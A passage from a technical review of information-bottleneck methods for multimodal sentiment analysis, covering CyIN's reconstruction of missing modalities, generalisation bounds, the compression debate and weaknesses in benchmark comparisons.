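Removing RCE's bottleneck lowers its accuracy on clean CMU-MOSI data from 89.3% to 87.8%. The ablation covers only clean data, so it is unclear whether the bottleneck causes RCE's lead under noise.

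### Reconstructing a missing modality

If a camera fails, a fusion model that trained on three modalities gets only two. Compression might help here because a short latent vector that holds mostly label-related content should be easier to reconstruct than raw features. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *CyIN*, build on this idea:

1. Encoders compress the features of each modality into latent vectors, with the usual KL penalty.
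2. From these latents, decoders reconstruct the features of the same modality and of the other modalities, and also predict the label.
3. Translator networks learn to predict one modality's latents from another's. Translating the result back must recover the original, which is the cycle in the method's name.
4. When a modality is missing, translated latents take its place before fusion.

Lin and colleagues put their multiplier on the prediction terms, so its value of 16 on CMU-MOSI gives a compression weight of 1/16, or about 0.06. Their formula also averages the KL term over 128 latent dimensions instead of summing it, which brings the weight per nat to about 0.0005, roughly half the weight in MIB.

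The translators receive only the modalities that remain, so they cannot add information about the label that those modalities lack, but they can give the fusion network a complete input of the kind it trained on. When two modalities remain, the formula adds their translations, although each translator learns to reproduce the whole latent. Two accurate translations would then add up to about twice the right value, unless the code averages them.

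The missing rate is the share of modality inputs that are absent. Each clip keeps at least one modality, so with three modalities the rate can't exceed two thirds. Lin and colleagues' 0.7 setting therefore leaves most clips with one randomly chosen modality. Every CyIN score is averaged over ten random seeds. Among the baselines, IMDer generates the missing modality with a diffusion model, and CPM-Net learns one shared representation from whichever inputs are available. CRA uses the same kind of network as CyIN's translator, a chain of small autoencoders, but without a bottleneck.

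| Dataset and metric | Model | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, F1 | CyIN | 86.3 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 72.6 | 65.9 |
| CMU-MOSI, F1 | IMDer | 85.7 | 84.1 | 76.6 | 72.2 | 65.1 |
| CMU-MOSEI, F1 | CyIN | 86.1 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI, F1 | CRA | 85.5 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| IEMOCAP, accuracy | CyIN | 66.1 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 55.3 | 48.6 |
| IEMOCAP, accuracy | IMDer | 64.4 | 60.9 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 47.7 |
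| IEMOCAP, accuracy | CPM-Net | 55.7 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 |

CyIN outperforms IMDer at every missing rate in the table, usually by a point or two. On CMU-MOSEI, CRA is within 0.6 points of CyIN at rates up to 0.5 and ahead at 0.7. CRA is much weaker on CMU-MOSI, where it reaches only 57.3 at 0.7. CPM-Net does poorly with complete data but beats CyIN by 3.6 points on IEMOCAP when most of the input is missing.

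Most of the decline on CMU-MOSI comes from losing the words. CyIN's F1 is 85.2 with text alone, 60.2 with audio alone and 57.7 with video alone. The average of these three is 67.7, close to its score of 65.9 at the highest missing rate. Losing audio and video has little effect. In the re-runs with RCE, C-MIB's Acc2 is 87.3 both with all three modalities and with text alone. A model that hardly uses audio and video can therefore appear robust to losing them.

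The ablations at a missing rate of 0.7 suggest that compression helps somewhat. Removing the compressed latent space lowers F1 on CMU-MOSI from 65.9 to 62.9, although this may also remove some supervision from the labels. Removing the translated latents instead lowers it to 56.7. F1 is 59.4 at a compression weight of 0.5, 65.9 at 0.06, 66.0 at 0.03 and 64.1 at 0.016, so light compression worked best and heavy compression did harm.

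These tests remove modalities at random. In real footage, whether a modality is missing often depends on what is happening, as when a speaker turns away from the camera in embarrassment. The survey by Wen and colleagues describes a medical example. Choi and colleagues put the diagnostic information unique to a chest X-ray at 5% when they analysed only complete records, and at 1.8% after correcting for which patients had missing data.

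### Superfluous information and the generalisation gap

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) connects compression to a model's error on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected loss on new examples and the average loss on the n training examples. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap is at most about

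√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n].

The first term is the superfluous information in the representation. In the second, I(φ;S) is the information that the weights of the trained encoder φ contain about the training set S. If the encoder was fixed before seeing the data, only the first term remains. With CMU-MOSI's 1,284 training clips, the expression is then 0.09 for 10 nats of superfluous information and 0.28 for 100 nats.

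The second term covers label memorisation, which a penalty on the representation does not prevent. Memorising n random yes-or-no labels requires n bits in the weights, so I(φ;S)/n does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The bound's main assumption is that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. In the canned-laughter example, laughter has less superfluous information than the genuine text cue, so the bound is tighter for the shortcut. This is correct for new clips from the same shows, where a model that relies on laughter will keep its 95% accuracy, but the bound doesn't cover a show without a laugh track.

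The Elastic Information Bottleneck, by Ni and colleagues, deals with a change of domain. Wen and colleagues report that its analysis splits the error in the new domain into the training error, the generalisation gap and the discrepancy between the representations of the two domains. It compares the usual penalty on I(X;Z) with a deterministic version that penalises the entropy H(Z). The two differ by the encoder's noise, since

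H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

Penalising H(Z) therefore also discourages noise in the encoder. This version has the smaller generalisation gap, while the usual one has the smaller discrepancy between domains, plausibly because adding the same noise to both domains can only make them harder to tell apart. The elastic version mixes the two penalties, and intermediate mixtures did better than either extreme when trained on one set of handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on another (USPS). The shape of a digit means the same thing in both sets, so this experiment tests a change of style but not a change in how a cue relates to the label.

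There is a separate, older dispute over whether ordinary networks generalise because they compress. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked small networks during training and reported that the layers first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input. They attributed good generalisation to this second phase. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase depended on the activation function. It appeared with functions that flatten out at the extremes, such as tanh, but generally not with the widely used ReLU, and networks without it could still generalise well. The measurements also depended on sorting activations into bins, because the exact mutual information between input and layer is usually infinite without added noise. Wen and colleagues regard the dispute as unsettled and treat the bottleneck as a design principle, not as a theory of why networks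 learn. The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues doesn't settle it either, since it shows that low superfluous information is one way to get a small generalisation gap, but not that networks get a small gap this way.

In *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025), Oh and colleagues add a variational bottleneck to the internal representations of multimodal large language models, which answer questions about images, during instruction tuning. They tested three models on 45 datasets covering 30 kinds of distribution shift, and report better robustness to unfamiliar inputs. This is a much broader test than any in sentiment analysis. But a model can handle unfamiliar images better and still rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training.

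### Why the comparisons are weak

In the comparison on clean CMU-MOSI data, RCE and seven re-run baselines use the same features, including text features from DeBERTa. The figures for three other recent models, MODS, PSA-MF and DecAlign, come from their original papers and range from 85.8 to 86.4. C-MIB, a 2022 design, appears to beat all three with 87.3, although it scored below them with BERT. As in the comparison of ITHP with MIB, the ranking probably reflects the text encoder more than the fusion method.

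A similar question applies to CyIN, which takes its audio and video features from ImageBind, a newer pretrained model. If the re-run baselines kept their original features, part of CyIN's lead comes from better inputs.

Most comparisons also rest on few training runs. RCE's headline Acc2 on CMU-MOSI is slightly above its five-run average, and six of the seven re-run competitors score inside the 95% interval around that average. RCE classifies only three more clips correctly than the best of them. On CMU-MOSEI, QMF scores 87.4 and RCE 87.3.

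Small validation sets also add uncertainty to the choice of settings. For each re-run model, the researchers tried thirty random settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. CMU-MOSI has 229 validation clips, so a validation accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about two points, and the chosen setting may have scored best by chance.

Re-runs with the same text encoder can also give different results. The CaMIB and RCE re-runs both use DeBERTa, and Jiang and Mai worked on both. On CMU-MOSEI, C-MIB had an MAE of 0.526 and ITHP 0.556 in the CaMIB re-runs. In the RCE re-runs, C-MIB had 0.551 and ITHP 0.529, which reverses their order. Each model's error differed by at least 0.025 between the two sets, more than twice RCE's lead over the next best model.
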